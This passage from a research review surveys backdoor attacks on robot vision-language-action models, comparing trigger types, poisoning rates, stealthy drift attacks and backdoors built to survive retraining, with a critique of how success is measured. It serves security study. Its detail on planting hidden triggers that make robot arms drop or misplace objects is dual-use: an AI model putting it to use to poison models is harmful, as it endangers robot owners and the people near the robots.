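In symbols, the composite score from the earlier example of the cup and the sponge is

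$$\text{ASR}=\min\!\left(1,\ \left(1-\frac{S_{\text{trig}}}{B_{\text{trig}}}\right)\cdot\frac{S_{\text{clean}}}{B_{\text{clean}}}\right)\times 100\%$$

S is the backdoored model's success rate, and B is the rate for the unmodified baseline. The subscripts show whether the trigger was present. With the pixel block on LIBERO-10, the baseline succeeded in 96.7% of trials both with and without the trigger. The backdoored model succeeded in 95.0% without it and 0% with it, so

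$$\left(1-\frac{0}{96.7}\right)\times\frac{95.0}{96.7}=1\times 0.982=98.2\%$$

The policy never succeeded when the trigger was present, so the missing 1.8 points come entirely from its slightly lower success rate without the trigger. Averaged over the four suites, the score was 98.3% for the block, 97.8% for the mug and 96.1% for the stick. Success with the trigger was zero in ten of the table's twelve cells, so differences among those ten scores reflect performance without the trigger, not the strength of the attack.

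Such differences can be tiny. In another table, the same clean success rate of 95.0% on LIBERO-10 gives a score of 100% instead of 98.2%, because the baseline is 95.0% instead of 96.7%. If each test had 60 trials, that baseline difference is one more failure by the unmodified model.

The formula does have an advantage over counting failures, since it gives no credit to an attack that breaks the model even without the trigger. The two simpler attacks made OpenVLA fail every triggered task, which would count as 100% success on the measure that Li, Zhao and colleagues use for untargeted attacks. Under the formula they score 0%, because the models also failed every task without the trigger.

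But the score doesn't reflect what the robot does when it fails. A backdoored arm that completes 95.0% of its normal tasks, and none when the trigger appears, would get 98.2% in the calculation above whether it stood still, gently put the soup down in the wrong place or swung into the person beside it. The figures show that the trigger stops the robot from doing its job, but they don't include collisions, force or speed.

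Later researchers tried to measure how robots failed. Li, Zhao and colleagues counted trials in which a robot stayed still separately from those in which it carried out a sequence chosen by the attacker. In *TrapVLA*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier attacks for recording only whether a task failed. Their test for a faulty grasp compares the gripper's position when it first closed with the position the attacker specified.

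### Removing one part at a time

An ablation removes parts of a method to find out which ones matter. BadVLA reports one on OpenVLA, and the figures below are averages over the four LIBERO suites.

| Version | Clean success | Attack score |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 96.7% | – |
| Full method | 95.9% | 98.8% |
| Without the separation term | 92.1% | 1.2% |
| Without the term that preserves clean features | 74.2% | 76.5% |
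| Without stage two | 0% | 0% |

Without the separation term, the second term in the stage-one loss, the robot worked almost as well with the trigger as without it. This is the best evidence that the backdoor comes from the gap between clean and triggered features rather than from a side effect of two-stage training.

In the next row, removing the term that preserves clean features lowers the score to 76.5% because the robot became worse at its ordinary tasks, not because the trigger became less disruptive. In each of the four suites, the score equals the backdoored model's clean success rate divided by the baseline's. On LIBERO-10, for example, 38.3 divided by 95.0 gives the reported 40.3%. The scores could match these ratios only if triggered success was still about zero.

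The separation term therefore creates the failure, while the other term and stage two keep the robot useful enough to deploy. None of them lets the attacker choose how the robot moves. BadVLA claims "precise control injection" in its introduction, but its closing section states that the study did not examine whether targeted backdoors work on VLAs.

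## Robots made to carry out a chosen action, October to November 2025

Three papers from October and November 2025 described backdoors that make a VLA carry out a particular action when a trigger appears, whereas BadVLA caused untargeted failures. *BEAT* had a similar aim for household agents, but a simulator performed the movements.

### A box with a toxic label

Zhou and colleagues called their attack GoBA, short for goal-oriented backdoor attack. In its main version, the trigger is a simulated box with a toxic-material label. The backdoor is meant to make the robot pick up the box and put it on the right-hand side of the work surface, whatever the user asked for. In one test task on the team's website, the instruction is to open a drawer.

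GoBA relies only on data poisoning, and its poisoned examples are complete demonstrations. A person used a hand controller to make the simulated arm move the box to its place, but the instruction attached to the recording still described the ordinary task.

The researchers recorded 12 such demonstrations for each of LIBERO's 40 tasks and released the collection as BadLIBERO. The main tests used a poisoning rate of 10%, so for each task the model trained on about five of these demonstrations for every 50 ordinary ones.

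### Touching the box and finishing the job

Zhou and colleagues sorted the triggered trials into three levels to distinguish a robot that carries out the attacker's task from one that drops the soup.

- **Level 1, no interaction.** The arm mostly stays where it is and touches nothing.
- **Level 2, attempt.** The gripper touches the object that the attacker wants moved, but the arm fails to pick it up or to put it in the right place.
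- **Level 3, completion.** The arm finishes the attacker's task.

The percentages below are averages over the four LIBERO suites, each tested three times. A few trials fit none of the levels, for example because the robot did its ordinary job.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed, no trigger | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 95% | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| OpenVLA | 80% | 3% | 37% | 58% |

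Both models almost always failed the user's task when the box was in view. OpenVLA failed it in 98.9% of trials and scored 99.6% on BadVLA's composite formula, but it finished the attacker's task in only 58% of trials. An arm that brushes against the box also gets the same Level 2 score as one that carries it most of the way.

Zhou and colleagues link the gap between the two models to π0's use of flow matching. But π0 is also the better robot controller in general, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of flow matching. General skill doesn't explain the whole gap either, because OpenVLA completed 93% of its ordinary tasks in the suite of simple pick-and-place tasks but only 63% of the attacker's. OpenVLA may have needed more than five examples per task.

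The backdoor didn't make either model noticeably worse at ordinary tasks. Without the trigger, success rates ranged from 0.3 percentage points below the unmodified model's to 5.2 points above. All of these tests took place in simulation.

### Colour, size and grip

Zhou and colleagues ran further tests on OpenVLA to find out which triggers work best, again with 10% poisoning. They replaced the toxic box with a packet of cookies for these tests. The success rates here are for level 3.

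The attack's success rate varied with the packet's colour. The arm completed the attacker's task in 62% of trials with the original packaging, 67% with a black packet, 73% with one covered in random noise and 77% with a white one. A model trained with the original packet also responded to the noisy one, and vice versa, but the plain black and white packets didn't substitute for the others.

The packet's size had little effect on success as long as it was the same in training and testing. The researchers shrank the packet to a tenth of its length in each direction (0.1% of its volume) and enlarged it to one and a half times its length (337.5% of its volume). Success stayed between 48 and 55%. The planted task in this test was to move the ordinary object to a new place while the packet lay in view, so that the robot wouldn't have to grasp a tiny or huge packet.

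The backdoor usually stopped working when the packet's size changed after training. The only exception was a model trained on the largest packet, which also responded to the normal one. This sensitivity to size makes accidental activation less likely, but it could be a problem for an attacker with a real robot. If the model learned how large the packet looks in the image, moving the camera closer could have the same effect as changing the packet's size.

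The attack depended more on how easily the arm could grasp the trigger object than on the object's size. With a knife, which the human operators had also found the hardest object to pick up, the arm completed the attacker's chosen action in 26% of trials and tried but failed in another 59%. The knife therefore still diverted the robot from its work in 85% of trials.

Extra copies of the trigger lowered the success rate. Adding a second packet far from the first reduced it from 62% to 55%, and adding a third close to the original reduced it to 27%. In some of these trials, the arm swung back and forth between packets. In others, it picked up the right packet and then stayed still until time ran out. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the nearby packet made the model act as if the object were still on the table.

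The planted task also affected the results. The attack succeeded in 62% of trials when the arm had to put the packet in a new place and 60% when it had to put the packet in the usual basket. Success fell to 49% when the arm had to move the ordinary object to the new place, and in 30% of those trials it touched nothing. The researchers count this last version as a failed attack, yet they count 52% with the smallest packet as a success, although the two results differ by less than three points. Their threshold therefore appears to be about 50%.

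### One demonstration for each task

When Zhou and colleagues lowered the poisoning rate from 10% to 2%, which left one manipulated demonstration per task, the arm completed the attacker's task in 66.5% of trials, down from 84.9%. At 1%, only half the tasks had a manipulated demonstration. The backdoor worked only for those tasks, and completion fell to 22.9%.

The model had apparently learned to take the object only when it appeared with particular instructions or scenes. An attacker who publishes a dataset would therefore need to include examples for each job the robot might be doing when the trigger appears.

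### Why plain poisoning worked this time

GoBA used plain data poisoning to plant a working backdoor in OpenVLA, although the same method had broken the model completely in *BadVLA*'s test. The most likely reason is that *BadVLA* paired its trigger with random commands, while GoBA used coherent demonstrations. This is an inference, because neither team compared the two kinds of training example with everything else held constant.

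OpenVLA's loss shows why random commands are so hard to learn. The model assigns a probability q_k to each of 256 bins for every number in a command. If the correct bin is random, with each bin equally likely, the average loss for that number is

$$-\frac{1}{256}\sum_{k=1}^{256}\log q_k\ \ge\ \log 256\approx 5.5$$

The loss is lowest when the model gives every bin the same probability. More training can't reduce it further on new examples, because nothing in the image predicts the answer. In a coherent demonstration, the image and the instruction predict the next command, so a model that gives the correct bin a probability of 90% has a loss of only about 0.1.

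A recorded demonstration also shows the result of each command. After the arm moves towards the box, the next image shows it nearer to the box and is paired with the command that should follow. If someone adds a trigger to images from an ordinary run and pairs them with random commands, the images still show the arm following its original path. A robot that obeyed the first random command would reach a position that the manipulated examples don't cover.

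GoBA's planted task also resembles what the model already does. The task is to grasp one object and put it down somewhere, and most LIBERO tasks teach the same skills, so the attacker mainly has to change which object the model picks up. Attention maps, which indicate the parts of the image that most influence the output, are consistent with this. Attention moved from the soup to the cookies in the backdoored OpenVLA, but not in an unmodified model.

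Random commands explain why the trigger produced no useful behaviour in *BadVLA*'s test, but they don't fully explain why the model also failed without the trigger. In principle, the model could have produced noise for triggered images and normal commands for the rest. Perhaps the loss on the triggered examples stayed high, so those examples kept causing large, erratic changes to weights that the ordinary tasks also needed.

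The gradient interference described in *ATAAT* may also have contributed, but later measurements suggest that interference alone doesn't necessarily cause a collapse. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, trained a newer version of OpenVLA on mixed data and found that clean and poisoned examples pulled the shared weights in conflicting directions in 68% of cases. In the same simulated setting, a model with the GoBA backdoor still completed 86% of its ordinary tasks.

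### Opening the gripper at a chosen moment

A few days after GoBA appeared, Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) described an attack with a much more limited aim in *TabVLA*. The trigger makes a robot open its gripper and drop what it is carrying, and they renamed the attack DropVLA in the 2026 revision.

The difference from GoBA is clearest in the seven numbers of a command. GoBA has to control all of them for the whole task, since the arm must find the box, grasp it, carry it and release it. DropVLA changes only the last number, which controls the gripper:

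$$(p_t,\ r_t,\ g_t)\ \longrightarrow\ (p_t,\ r_t,\ \text{open})$$

The rest of the movement can continue normally after the gripper opens, and the falling object causes the damage. But the attacker has to control the timing. Opening the gripper does nothing if the robot hasn't picked anything up, but could be dangerous while it is holding a pan of hot oil.

Xu and colleagues made the poisoned examples by adding a trigger to ordinary demonstrations and changing the gripper command. Changing a few isolated steps didn't work. The model they attacked predicts several commands at a time, so a partly altered sequence mixed clean and poisoned commands, and training became unstable. The attack worked when they changed an unbroken run of steps in the same way.

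This supports the explanation for GoBA's success, because consistent labels worked where contradictory ones failed. It also shows that an attacker doesn't always need new recordings of the unwanted behaviour. A single action like opening the gripper takes effect at once, so the model doesn't have to learn what to do afterwards.

### A red dot against a word

In the simulated tests, the trigger appeared just after the arm had lifted an object, and an attack counted as successful if the gripper opened within 0.05 seconds. The visual trigger was a digital red dot in the top-left corner of the image, and the text trigger was the word "carefully" at the end of the instruction. Each success rate is an average over three separately trained models.

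| Demonstrations poisoned | Red dot | Word | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.25% | 99.8% | 66.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.31% | 98.7% | 31.2% | 98.2% |

The lowest rate corresponds to one or two demonstrations in a suite of 500. Success on ordinary tasks without the trigger stayed above 95% throughout, so an owner would have had little reason for suspicion. The gripper typically opened after 7 to 10 milliseconds of simulated time, which excludes the time a real computer needs to process an image.

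The average success rates for the trigger word are misleading because, with so few poisoned examples, each model either learned the word or missed it almost completely. At a poisoning rate of 1.25%, the standard deviation was 57 percentage points, which fits two models that almost always dropped the object and one that almost never did. At 0.31%, the figures fit one model with a success rate of about 92% and two with rates close to zero.

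Xu and colleagues trained a model on poisoned examples that all contained two triggers, a word and a dot. The attack still worked every time when they removed the word, but its success rate fell to 1% when they removed the dot. The model had learned to respond only to the dot, so combining the triggers did not prevent the dot alone from activating the backdoor by accident.

The visual backdoor also worked on tasks that the manipulated data didn't cover. When models poisoned in one LIBERO suite were tested in another, they dropped the object in 96% of usable trials with the dot and 1% with the word. GoBA's backdoor, at 1% poisoning, didn't work even on other tasks in the same suite. This difference is plausible because opening the gripper is the same action in every task, while picking up and moving a particular box isn't.

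Changing the dot's shape, size or opacity made no difference, but moving it did. For the model trained on the dot alone, the attack's success rate fell from 99.5% to 85.5% when the dot was in the bottom-right corner, and to 0.5% when it was in the centre. *BadVLA*'s trigger had worked almost equally well in different places. *BadVLA* used a training objective designed to change the image features, whereas DropVLA trained on examples that always had the dot in the same corner.

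### Two hundred trials on a real arm

If a camera moves with the robot, an object on a table can't stay in one corner of the image. Xu and colleagues tested an attack under this condition on a Franka arm, a seven-jointed research robot, with a model called π0-fast. They manipulated 4% of the demonstrations and used a blue cube as the trigger. With the cube in the same place as in training, the attack succeeded in 20% of 200 trials.

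They attribute the low rate to changes in the cube's position in the image. The simulated results make this likely, but the robot's ordinary mistakes may also have contributed, because it can't drop an object it failed to pick up. The paper doesn't report how often the arm dropped things when the cube was absent, which would also help to interpret the result.

The cube stayed in view throughout each trial, so the experiment didn't test DropVLA's distinctive feature, the attacker's ability to choose when to trigger the action. In simulation, software inserted the dot exactly when the object reached the chosen height. An attacker using a physical trigger would have to bring it into view at the right time and in roughly the right place.

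*AttackVLA* reports the same 20% for this attack, with the same arm, model, poisoning rate and number of trials. Several researchers worked on both papers, so the two probably describe one experiment and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

### An object and a phrase

Li, Zhao and colleagues published *AttackVLA* in November 2025. They compared existing attacks and introduced a new one, BackdoorVLA, in which a physical object and an added word together trigger a long sequence of actions. In simulation, the object was a popcorn container and the word was "magic". For each task, they chose the planted sequence at random from the demonstrations in the same LIBERO suite.

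They claimed that targeted attacks of this length were still missing, but Zhou and colleagues had published GoBA a month earlier. The benchmark doesn't include GoBA.

The table gives the percentage of triggered trials in which the robot carried out the chosen sequence, at 4% poisoning. The last column is the average success rate on ordinary tasks without the trigger.

| Model | Object | Spatial | Goal | Long tasks | Average | Ordinary tasks |
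|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 100% | 90% | 92% | 19% | 75% | 88% |
| SpatialVLA | 88% | 53% | 44% | 21% | 52% | 61% |
| π0-fast | 57% | 82% | 10% | 44% | 48% | 76% |

The overall average is 58.4%, the same as GoBA's result on OpenVLA. The two figures aren't comparable, because GoBA used the same short task in every suite, while BackdoorVLA used long sequences in the suite of long tasks. Li, Zhao and colleagues also attribute the low success in that suite to its small number of manipulated examples. Raising the poisoning rate from 4% to 10% increased OpenVLA's success on the long tasks from 19% to 49%.

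Elsewhere, more poisoning didn't reliably raise the success rate. In the Spatial suite, the rate for π0-fast was 44% with 2% of the data poisoned, 82% with 4% and 41% with 10%. These swings suggest that results vary a lot between training runs. Another table in the paper lists the average for π0-fast as 43%, rather than the 48% given above.

In tests on a real Franka arm running π0-fast, the triggers were a blue cube and the same added word. When triggered, one backdoored model was meant to put a piece of fried chicken in a rubbish bin, and another was meant to put it on a plate. The attack succeeded in 50% of trials, only slightly below the 60% of ordinary tasks the robot completed without the triggers. A 50% success rate is much better evidence of control than a 50% failure rate would be, because a clumsy robot may often fail but is unlikely to put the chicken in the chosen place by accident.

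But the cube alone may not have been enough to make the robot carry out the chosen action. If so, someone would also have to get the word into the instruction, which requires access to the robot's software or a user who happens to say it.

### When words beat objects

*AttackVLA*'s simulated comparison of triggers seems to contradict DropVLA's. Across all three models, BackdoorVLA succeeded in 67% of trials with the word alone, 46% with the object alone and 58% with both. With OpenVLA on the Goal suite, the word worked every time and the object only 5% of the time.

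How much a trigger varies may explain the conflict better than whether it is a word or an image. DropVLA's dot occupied the same pixels in every poisoned image, so it was as constant as a word, whereas a popcorn container can look different from one image to the next. DropVLA's word also worked perfectly at 5% poisoning, close to the 4% in *AttackVLA*, and became unreliable only with fewer poisoned examples. Both papers' results fit the idea that a model learns a constant signal more easily than a variable one, although neither tests this directly.

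Li, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the two triggers interfere with each other during training, which would explain why adding the object made the word less effective. Their comparison uses separately trained models, so it can't show whether the model trained on both triggers responds only when both are present. In DropVLA's test, the word had no effect on the corresponding model.

### What the benchmark found about earlier attacks

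*AttackVLA* concludes that earlier attacks mostly made robots fail or stop moving. The effect of RoboGCG, which adds optimised text to the instruction, depended heavily on the model, as with the adversarial patches discussed earlier. It worked in 79% of trials on OpenVLA, 7% on SpatialVLA and none on π0-fast. With its red dot, the first version of DropVLA had average success rates of between 74% and 97% on these models.

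The benchmark lists DropVLA among the attacks that leave a robot static, although DropVLA makes the robot drop objects. The attack's success rate was lower in the Goal suite, where some tasks don't require the robot to release anything.

Ordinary failures can also inflate an attack's score. SpatialVLA in the suite of long tasks is an extreme case. BadVLA's red mug made the model fail every trial there, but versions with the BackdoorVLA backdoor completed only 14 to 23% of these tasks even without a trigger. A trigger with no effect could therefore have scored around 80% on the same measure.

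### Robots that start the task but don't finish it

In November 2026, Huang and colleagues retested GoBA and BackdoorVLA with only 1% of the demonstrations poisoned. The attacker's task was to put a trigger object on a plate, so these tests didn't repeat the original experiments exactly. Each cell gives the percentage of triggered trials in which the robot completed the attacker's task, then the percentage in which it failed the user's task, averaged over the four LIBERO suites.

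| Model | GoBA | BackdoorVLA |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 7.7 / 94.2 | 10.6 / 93.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 17.2 / 79.5 | 16.8 / 70.3 |
| π0 | 13.3 / 73.3 | 17.9 / 74.8 |
| π0.5 | 13.9 / 73.9 | 16.6 / 72.3 |

OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 are newer versions of OpenVLA and π0. With so few manipulated examples, both attacks disrupted the robot far more often than they controlled it. Some of the failures had little to do with the trigger. On long tasks, the poisoned training for the GoBA backdoor mainly made OpenVLA-OFT perform worse overall. The backdoored model failed 43.4% of trials with the trigger and 41.8% without it, compared with a published failure rate of 5.5% for the clean model.

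Zhou and colleagues had reported almost no loss of ordinary performance with ten times as much poisoning, so the damage probably depends on the model and training details as well as the poisoning rate.

Huang and colleagues then divided the attacker's task into approaching, grasping, lifting, releasing and stably placing the object. In the Spatial suite, OpenVLA-OFT nearly always moved towards the object under both attacks. With GoBA, the share of trials that completed each stage fell by 50 percentage points between lifting and releasing. With BackdoorVLA, it fell by 45 points between releasing the object and placing it stably on the plate.

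## Subtler triggers, less poisoned data and backdoors that survive retraining, 2026

The robot backdoors of 2025 were hard to use outside a laboratory. Most needed a conspicuous object or mark in the camera's view, the misbehaviour was often easy to see, and an owner might weaken the backdoor by training the model further. In 2026, several groups each addressed one or two of these limitations. No attack overcame them all, and most of the evidence still comes from simulation.

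### The arm's starting pose

A joint sensor gives almost the same reading whenever the arm is in the same position, whatever the lighting. In January 2026, Guo, Jiang and colleagues used this stability in *State Backdoor*. Before a task starts, the model reads the angles of the arm's six joints,

$$s_0=(\theta_1,\theta_2,\dots,\theta_6)$$

and the backdoor activates when the arm starts from s₀ + t instead, where t is a small change to the angles. If t is large, the arm looks oddly bent, and if it is tiny, the model doesn't learn to notice it. The researchers therefore had a program search for a change that was small but still learnable. The program used a stand-in model, so the attacker needs no access to the victim's. The attacker only has to poison the data, at a rate of 10% in the main tests.

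The poisoned demonstrations are ordinary ones with every command reversed, so a movement to the left becomes a movement to the right. The researchers also tried random movements with SmolVLA, a small open VLA. The attack then succeeded in 71% of trials on average, and the model completed 75% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 90% and 91% for reversed movements. This supports the earlier explanation of GoBA's success, that coherent examples are easier to learn than random ones. But random movements didn't make SmolVLA collapse completely, whereas OpenVLA had collapsed completely in *BadVLA*'s test.

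The main experiments used a real SO-101, a cheap robot arm with some 3D-printable parts. It had to put a block in a bin, open a drawer, press a button, insert a peg and push a tennis ball. The table gives averages over the five tasks. An attack counts as successful if the robot fails the task.

| Model | Ordinary success, unmodified | Ordinary success, pose backdoor | Attack success, pose | Attack success, BadVLA |
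|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 83% | 81% | 96% | 64% |
| Diffusion Policy | 88% | 87% | 92% | 70% |
| SmolVLA | 91% | 89% | 91% | 65% |
| π0 | 98% | 96% | 95% | 72% |
| OpenVLA | 93% | 92% | 94% | 67% |

The pose attack's success rate ranged from 89.5 to 98.3% across the 25 combinations of model and task, and was below 90% in only one. The researchers call all five models VLAs, although ACT and Diffusion Policy are smaller imitation-learning models that normally take no written instruction.

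These are some of the highest success rates for any robot backdoor on real hardware, but Guo and colleagues leave out an important control, which is how often an unmodified model fails when it starts from the altered pose. The change in pose is small, so it probably doesn't cause most of the failures by itself, but it could cause some. The decimals are also puzzling, because 100 trials per task can't give 98.3% unless the figure averages several runs.

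In simulation, the pose had no clear advantage over BadVLA. On the three shorter LIBERO suites, it succeeded in 82 to 90% of trials, compared with 83 to 89% for BadVLA. This fits the researchers' explanation that a pose works better on real robots because cameras there are less reliable. The results on the long tasks are harder to explain. ACT completed 48.3% of them without the trigger, so it failed 51.7%, yet the attack success rate was 45.7%. If that rate is the share of triggered trials that failed, as the paper defines it, the robot did slightly better with the trigger.

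Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, later re-created the attack on SmolVLA using recorded data from two tasks. It succeeded on 86% of test frames for one task and 74% for the other. However, they fed the model the altered joint angles at every step, regardless of the arm's actual position. Because this trigger was digital, the result confirms that a model can learn to respond to altered joint angles, but not that putting a real arm in a particular pose is enough to trigger the backdoor.

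Guo and colleagues assume that the attacker is a maintenance technician, who has a legitimate reason to reposition the joints. A technician could also sabotage the arm more directly, but a slightly altered pose leaves no strange object behind, and the failure would look like an ordinary fault. Many arms return to a stored home position before each job, so the technician would have to change that setting too.

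A dataset's owner could also use the method legitimately, by planting a secret pose in the data and later checking whether someone else's model reacts to it. When the researchers tested sets of candidate poses, the planted one produced the strongest reaction in 97% of cases. This suggests that the backdoor is fairly specific, but not how similar another pose must be to trigger it by accident.

### Upside-down cups and covered mugs

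FlowHijack, the attack by An and colleagues on flow-matching models, is triggered by a change in something already in the scene, such as a cup turned upside down. They presented it at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026.

A flow-matching model such as π0 starts with a chunk of random movements, ε, and gradually turns it into a usable chunk, A. During training, the researchers mix the two in varying proportions:

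$$A_\tau=(1-\tau)\,\varepsilon+\tau A,\qquad 0\le\tau\le1$$

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the demonstrated movement. The network learns the direction from the noise to the movement, A − ε. When the robot is working, A is unknown, so the network estimates the direction from the image, the instruction and the half-finished chunk, takes a small step that way and repeats. These steps gradually turn random noise into a sensible movement.

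An attacker can poison OpenVLA by replacing the correct action bin with another in the training data. A flow-matching model has no bins, and its final movement depends on many small steps. An and colleagues therefore changed the directions the model learns to follow at those steps. When the trigger is present, the early directions point towards a wrong movement. The later ones, which mostly refine the details, receive no special training.

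They argue that the remaining steps amplify the early error. If the path were straight and the later arrows stayed the same, the error would persist without growing, so any amplification must come from the later arrows changing in response to the altered chunk. They also give a simpler explanation, that the early steps roughly determine where the arm will go, so an attacker who controls those steps controls the destination.

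They tried two kinds of wrong movement in simulation. One sends the arm to a fixed pose, and the other adds a small offset so that the gripper misses. For comparison, they adapted BadVLA to π0. The table shows the percentage of triggered tasks that failed, averaged over the four LIBERO suites.

| Trigger | Adapted BadVLA | FlowHijack, fixed pose | FlowHijack, small offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patch | 99% | 96% | 92% |
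| State of an object | 39% | 76% | 82% |
| Background detail | 41% | 89% | 89% |

BadVLA, the older attack, worked very well on a flow-matching model when the trigger was a white patch, which weakens the claim that such models need a new kind of attack. FlowHijack's advantage was with subtle triggers, mainly in the Goal and Spatial suites, where it succeeded 73 to 100% of the time and BadVLA succeeded only 11 to 15% of the time. In the Object suite, both succeeded 67 to 73% of the time.

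An and colleagues suggest that BadVLA struggles because it must make the model's vision part treat an upright cup and an inverted one as very different, although earlier training taught that part to ignore such details. FlowHijack relies more on the part that generates movement.

The cup backdoor was also quite selective. The robot failed only about 10% of its tasks when the cup was upright or on its side. With an inverted cup, the attack succeeded at least 95% of the time in several positions and at half or double the normal size. GoBA's trigger, by contrast, usually stopped working when its size changed after training.

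The researchers then tested the attack on a real Franka arm, with five tasks at a desk and five in a kitchen. The triggers included a white bag in the background, a person wearing a watch and a lid on a cup. In one example, the bag made the gripper hover away from an ink bottle and miss it. In another, a covered cup made the gripper stop short of a bowl's rim and close on air. An and colleagues write that the robot consistently failed when the trigger was present, but they give no success rates or numbers of trials for the real arm, so the tests show only that the attack can work on hardware.

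Almost anyone in the room could put a lid on a cup or wear a watch, so these triggers could also activate the backdoor by accident.

### Misses that look like ordinary mistakes

The misbehaviour in the earlier attacks is often obvious to someone watching, as in the simulated runs of BadVLA, GoBA and DropVLA shown in *TMT* (2026), which describes a detector for robots in operation. FlowHijack's small offset is less conspicuous. An and colleagues also trained the model to keep its speed close to normal during the attack. Without this training, the gripper's speed in one simulated task fluctuated and exceeded 20 metres a second, compared with a normal peak of 6 to 7. The unit is probably wrong, since even the normal peak is several times faster than a real Franka arm can move, but the comparison still shows that the extra training smoothed the movement.

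Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *SilentDrift*, went further by making each individual error tiny. Each command in a chunk tells the arm how far to move from where it is, so if the attacker adds a small error eₖ to each of K commands, the arm ends up displaced by

$$\Delta p=\sum_{k=1}^{K} e_k$$

For example, an error of one millimetre in each of eight commands adds up to eight millimetres before the model uses another picture. That could be enough to miss the edge of a cup. An ordinary model could correct its course with the next picture, but a backdoored one may repeat the error if the trigger is still there.

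The planted error begins and ends without a sudden change in speed or acceleration. Xu and colleagues also poisoned only the part of each demonstration in which the arm approaches the object, where a small deviation matters most. In LIBERO, the attack success rate was 93.2% with less than 2% of the data poisoned, and the model completed 95.3% of its tasks without the trigger. The attack was more effective on simple tasks than on the more complex Goal suite. They attribute this partly to the robot having more chances to recover, which suggests that the attack success rate counts failed tasks.

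In the published frames, a triggered run looks the same as a normal one. Someone reviewing the footage might conclude that the arm had missed, as robot arms often do. Although this makes the attack hard to recognise, the attacker's options are limited, because a drift of a few millimetres can spoil a grasp but can't make the arm fetch a knife.

The published results are from simulation. The trigger is visual, so anyone who could get it into a real robot's camera view could use it, preferably during the approach. The attacker needs a way to add demonstrations to the training data, but no access to the victim's training process.

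When Syeda and Elmahallawy tried to reproduce the attack on SmolVLA with 2% poisoning, its success rate was 0% on both of their datasets. They conclude that the model hadn't learned the backdoor. But the trigger still changed the predicted movements, more than in two of their own attacks that they count as successful. Their main measure is based on the first predicted movement, where an error that grows from zero would be smallest. The result casts some doubt on how well the attack transfers to other models, but it isn't a clear failure to replicate.

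### Surviving the owner's retraining

Companies usually fine-tune a downloaded robot model on their own arm, cameras and tasks, which may erase a backdoor. In February 2026, Zhou, Wei and colleagues described INFUSE, an attack designed to survive this step. The attacker publishes a base model and has no control over what the owner does with it.

The researchers first fine-tuned a clean model on several sets of tasks and measured how much each part changed. The parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that output movements and read the robot's joints. The attacker plants the backdoor only in the stable parts and freezes the rest. When the owner later fine-tunes the model, most of the changes happen outside the parts that hold the backdoor.

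The researchers tested this by planting a backdoor triggered by a blue mug and then fine-tuning the model on clean data, as an owner would. The figures below are attack scores after that fine-tuning, calculated with BadVLA's composite formula.

| Model and test | BadVLA | INFUSE |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 32% | 95% |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 45% | 86% |
| SpatialVLA, SimplerEnv | 39% | 92% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, real Franka arm | 37% | 80% |

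The simulated results on LIBERO are convincing. After retraining, OpenVLA with the INFUSE backdoor completed 92 to 98% of its tasks without the mug and at most 5.4% with it.

The test on the real arm is weaker evidence than its score of 80% implies. The arm had to knock objects over, cover them with a towel and put them in a box, and even the unmodified model completed only 29% of these tasks. The mug reduced the INFUSE model's success rate from 28% to 5%, and the BadVLA model's from 28% to 19%. The difference between the attacks is probably real, but an owner whose robot already failed seven times in ten might not notice either of them, or might not use the robot at all.

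A further test in simulation shows that the backdoor's location matters. The score after retraining was 42% when Zhou, Wei and colleagues planted the backdoor in every part of the model, 11% when they used only the parts that change most, and 95% when they used only the stable parts. When the backdoor is planted throughout the model, much of it is apparently stored in places that the owner later overwrites.

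But location can't be the whole explanation, because BadVLA also makes its first changes in the vision part, one of the stable parts, and still lost most of its effect after retraining. This is possibly because BadVLA only makes the features of a triggered image unusual and never teaches the model what to do with them. An owner's retraining could then teach the rest of the model to act normally despite those features. INFUSE trains the vision and language parts together to produce a particular wrong movement, which may be harder to undo.

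*ATAAT* makes a similar argument about storing a backdoor in parameters that later training rarely uses. Other attacks survived to varying degrees without targeting the most stable parts. After 10,000 steps of clean fine-tuning, FlowHijack's success rate fell from 100% to 68% in the Goal suite and from 73% to 56% in the Spatial suite. The secret pose in *State Backdoor* also became harder to detect as fine-tuning continued. Further training had almost completely removed the backdoor from the driving model that Ni and colleagues attacked. Because results vary this much, an owner can't assume that ordinary fine-tuning has made a downloaded model safe.

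Anyone with a blue mug could set off INFUSE's backdoor, on purpose or by accident.

### Two poisoned demonstrations in 202

In November 2026, Huang and colleagues found that with only 1% of the data poisoned, the GoBA and BackdoorVLA attacks usually made a robot start the attacker's task but not finish it. They designed an attack that makes the robot finish far more often. It adjusts the trigger object's appearance, size and position to suit the model, and it keeps the training on clean and poisoned examples partly separate so that the clean examples don't weaken the effect of the poisoned ones.

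In simulation, the robot completed the attacker's task in 78% of triggered trials, averaged over four models and the four LIBERO suites, compared with 16% for the best earlier attack. The new attack also reduced ordinary performance less, to about four percentage points below the published results for clean models.

The attacker controls the training and has full access to the model, so the low poisoning rate doesn't show that a stranger could achieve this by uploading a few files. But most of the improvement came from the trigger's design. In one suite, the attack succeeded 20% of the time with the original object and 86% with the adjusted one. With the adjusted object but a single shared set of weight changes, it still succeeded 69% of the time. Someone who could only supply data might therefore get much of the benefit, but the researchers didn't test that case, and designing the object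 would still require a copy of a similar model.

They then trained π0.5 to control a real six-jointed arm, the AgileX PiPER. Each of four tasks had 200 clean demonstrations and two poisoned ones. The trigger was an extra blue cup, and the planted behaviour was to put that cup on a white plate even though the user's instruction had not changed. Each percentage below comes from 20 trials.

| User's task | Completed, no cup | Cup put on plate | User's task failed with cup |
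|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bowl on the plate | 70% | 60% | 80% |
| Put a toy apple in a bowl | 70% | 40% | 100% |
| Put a yellow cup in a tray | 70% | 60% | 90% |
| Longer task with apple, bowl and tray | 30% | 70% | 90% |

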